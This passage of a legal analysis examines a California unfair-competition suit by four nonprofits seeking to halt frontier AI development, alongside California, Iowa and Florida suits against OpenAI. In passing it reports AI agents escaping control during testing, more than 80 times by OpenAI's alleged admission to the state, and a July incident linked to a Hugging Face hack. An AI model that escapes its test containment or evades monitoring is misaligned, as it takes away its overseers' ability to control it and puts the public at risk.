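The UCL suits the plaintiffs because they can sue without anyone having been hurt in an accident, and can do so in state court, where the federal rules on standing do not apply. Until 2004, anybody could sue under the law on behalf of the public without having lost anything. Some lawyers abused this by threatening small businesses, such as car repair shops and restaurants, over trivial violations and demanding settlements. Voters responded by passing Proposition 64, which requires private plaintiffs to show a loss of money or property.

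A small loss is enough to give a plaintiff standing to sue. In Kwikset v. Superior Court (2011), the California Supreme Court let people sue because they had bought locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A." An advocacy group that has bought nothing has to show some other loss.

California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023) gave advocacy groups a way to show that they had lost money. The association, which represents doctors, objected that the insurer Aetna was punishing doctors for sending patients to providers outside its network. Its staff spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy, advising doctors and lobbying against it. The California Supreme Court held that this time could count as lost money, because the association had paid for it and the staff would otherwise have spent it on other work. The main conditions were that the group was responding to a threat to its existing mission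 and that the spending was separate from the cost of suing.

The sums can be tiny. At an invented wage of $50 an hour, 200 hours of staff time would cost

200 × $50 = $10,000,

and a group that had lost that much could ask for an order affecting companies worth trillions of dollars.

A federal court would probably have dismissed the groups' suit for lack of standing. In FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine (2024), doctors who opposed an abortion drug said they had spent heavily on studies and petitions against it. The US Supreme Court ruled that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing".

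Swenson reports that the four plaintiffs claim to have diverted resources from planned work, as the Aetna ruling requires. Public Citizen's claim is fairly easy to believe because it has long done consumer work. The Alliance for Secure AI has a harder argument, because it exists to warn people about AI and can hardly say that doing so diverted it from its usual work. The companies can also ask whether the groups spent the money responding to hacking that had already happened or to a disaster they only feared. In the Aetna case, doctors were already dealing with the policy when the association's staff started working on it. But the suit can probably go ahead if even one of the four plaintiffs meets the test.

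The companies might try to move the case to federal court. That would be difficult because most of them have their headquarters in California, and federal law generally stops defendants from moving a state-law case out of their home state's courts. It could also be pointless, because a federal judge who decided that the groups lacked standing would usually send the case back to San Francisco rather than dismiss it.

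### The companies' own warnings

Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs used interviews and blog posts as proof that executives knew their products were dangerous, which plaintiffs in the asbestos and tobacco cases spent years looking for. The complaint quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, predicting in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". It also cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who puts the risk that AI's future goes very badly at about 25%, and Elon Musk of SpaceX, who compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". Other evidence includes a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" and a milder statement by Mark Zuckerberg of Meta about keeping control of superintelligence.

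Courts usually exclude statements made outside court as hearsay, but they admit a party's own statements as evidence against that party only. Amodei's 25% estimate is therefore not evidence against Google. OpenAI can add that Altman made his remark about the end of the world before the company was founded that December.

The warnings are good evidence that the companies knew of the danger, which would matter a great deal after an accident, when a defendant would want to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. They are weaker evidence that the next model will do harm. Amodei's one-in-four estimate covers everything that could go wrong with AI, whoever builds it, and is not specific to Anthropic's next model. The complaint also cites Anthropic's warning to investors, in a securities filing, that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning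 is a formal statement, but companies write such warnings broadly because investors can sue over omitted risks.

Using executives' candid statements against them in court may lead other executives to stop talking about catastrophic risk, much as Meta's lawyers allegedly tried to limit research on teenagers. The public would then know less about what the people building these systems believe.

The companies might argue that the suit punishes speech and file an anti-SLAPP motion, which could stop discovery at the start. The motion would probably fail. In Park v. Board of Trustees (2017), the California Supreme Court held that such a motion can succeed only if the speech itself is the wrong the plaintiff is suing over, not just evidence of some other wrong. The four groups object to building the systems, and would presumably object just as much if Altman had said nothing.

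### Defenses the companies are likely to raise

No defendant had filed a response by November 13, according to Bot Mutiny, so any account of their defenses is still a prediction. California gives defendants 30 days to respond after they receive the complaint, which made the first responses due in mid-December at the earliest. Meta declined to comment to Reuters, and the other defendants did not immediately reply.

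The companies will almost certainly argue that the decision belongs to legislators. California's appeals courts have told trial judges to stay out of UCL cases that would make them run a complicated industry or set economic policy. The companies can add that the legislature has already dealt with frontier AI in SB 53 and chose not to stop developers from building anything. The plaintiffs have a reasonable legal answer. In Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular (1999), the California Supreme Court ruled that conduct is safe from a UCL suit if the legislature has permitted it, but not merely because the legislature hasn't banned it. SB 53 does not license anyone to build a dangerous model, and it preserves existing remedies. A trial judge may still be reluctant to halt an industry on the strength of that distinction.

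A free-speech defense would be broader than the one in the chatbot cases, because the order would stop companies from making a system at all, not just from letting it say certain things. The plaintiffs can point to Arcara v. Cloud Books (1986), in which New York authorities used a nuisance law to close an adult bookstore where customers were soliciting and having sex. The US Supreme Court held that the closure did not violate the First Amendment, because the authorities were acting against the sex and not the books. That precedent would fit an order against agents that break into computers well, but it would fit an order against every more capable model much less well, because that order would also prevent better translation and better essays.

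Preemption looks weaker because Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models that could displace California's. The companies may instead rely on foreign policy. In American Insurance Association v. Garamendi (2003), the US Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with agreements the president had made with European governments. A company could argue that a freeze in San Francisco would interfere with the president's policy of staying ahead of China. It might also cite the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed on September 29. But according to EconoTimes, the accord is a voluntary promise to commission outside safety checks, with no fixed timetable or penalty. It is also a promise by two companies, whereas Garamendi involved agreements between governments.

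Each company can contest causation by arguing that it did not do what another company's agents did. The specific incidents at the start of the complaint involve models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if a judge found that those two companies had created a nuisance, the judge would need evidence about Meta before freezing its research. The larger disaster depends on a chain of events that have not happened, the same problem that defeats such claims in federal court.

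The plaintiffs' biggest problem is probably the breadth of the order they seek. An injunction should go no further than necessary to prevent the unlawful practice. If the practice is letting agents escape during tests, a judge could order better isolation and constant monitoring, and leave the rest of the research alone. The plaintiffs have to prove that nothing less than a freeze would work. They argue that lesser measures would fail because the companies do not understand their own systems and have no reliable way to control them.

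Hetzscholdt thinks the plaintiffs have good evidence of safety problems but will find it much harder to justify the injunction. He objects that they treat incomplete understanding as a complete lack of control, and points out that society allows aircraft and medicines although nobody can predict them perfectly. The comparison only partly helps the companies, because a government agency has to approve an aircraft design or a new drug before anyone can sell it.

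Practicing lawyers had doubts about such suits even before this one. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* asked whether anyone could sue to prevent an existential disaster and summed up the lawyers' answer as "not so fast".

Even without winning a freeze, the plaintiffs could obtain documents from the companies. In California, they can normally start requesting them soon after serving the complaint, without waiting for a ruling on whether it states a valid claim, although the judge can postpone this. If the judge did order a freeze, the companies could slow down without agreeing among themselves to stop releasing better models, which would risk an antitrust suit. Obeying an injunction imposed over their objections would not be such an agreement.

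### Narrower suits by the states

Four days after the nonprofits sued, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court under the same two laws. Bonta can ask for penalties and does not have to show that the state lost money. His suit names only OpenAI and mostly concerns how the company secures and monitors its tests. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and that it stonewalled the state's investigation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

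The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, that would come to

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is nothing to OpenAI. A judge could count misleading statements to customers as well, and the total might then be far higher. Bonta is also asking for any profits from the alleged violations and for an order to fix the problem. OpenAI's public reply was that the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, as Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports. This is a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but not much of a defense, and it rather helps the nonprofits, who sued four of the other laboratories too.

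Iowa took a similar approach a month earlier. Most of its suit against OpenAI, which Attorney General Brenna Bird announced on October 14, accuses the company of consumer fraud over ChatGPT's dangers to children. Like the nonprofits, Bird used an executive's words. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that she quoted Altman's view that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. But the suit also makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and Bernard and Hendrix note that the state suits cite the company's own admissions about the July incident. A judge could rule for Iowa on that claim without deciding whether anyone should build superintelligence, and could order safer tests without defining "more capable". If the claim rests on consumer law, though, Iowa will have to explain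 how that law applies to an experiment that wasn't sold to consumers.

Florida asked for something in between in September, when it sought a court order barring OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November. Bot Mutiny recounts that OpenAI told Reuters it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards in place. Florida's motion may not have been the main reason for the pause, since OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of the July incident and a new investigation by California. Even so, the pause covered part of what the four nonprofits would ask for in November, and it began before any judge had ruled.
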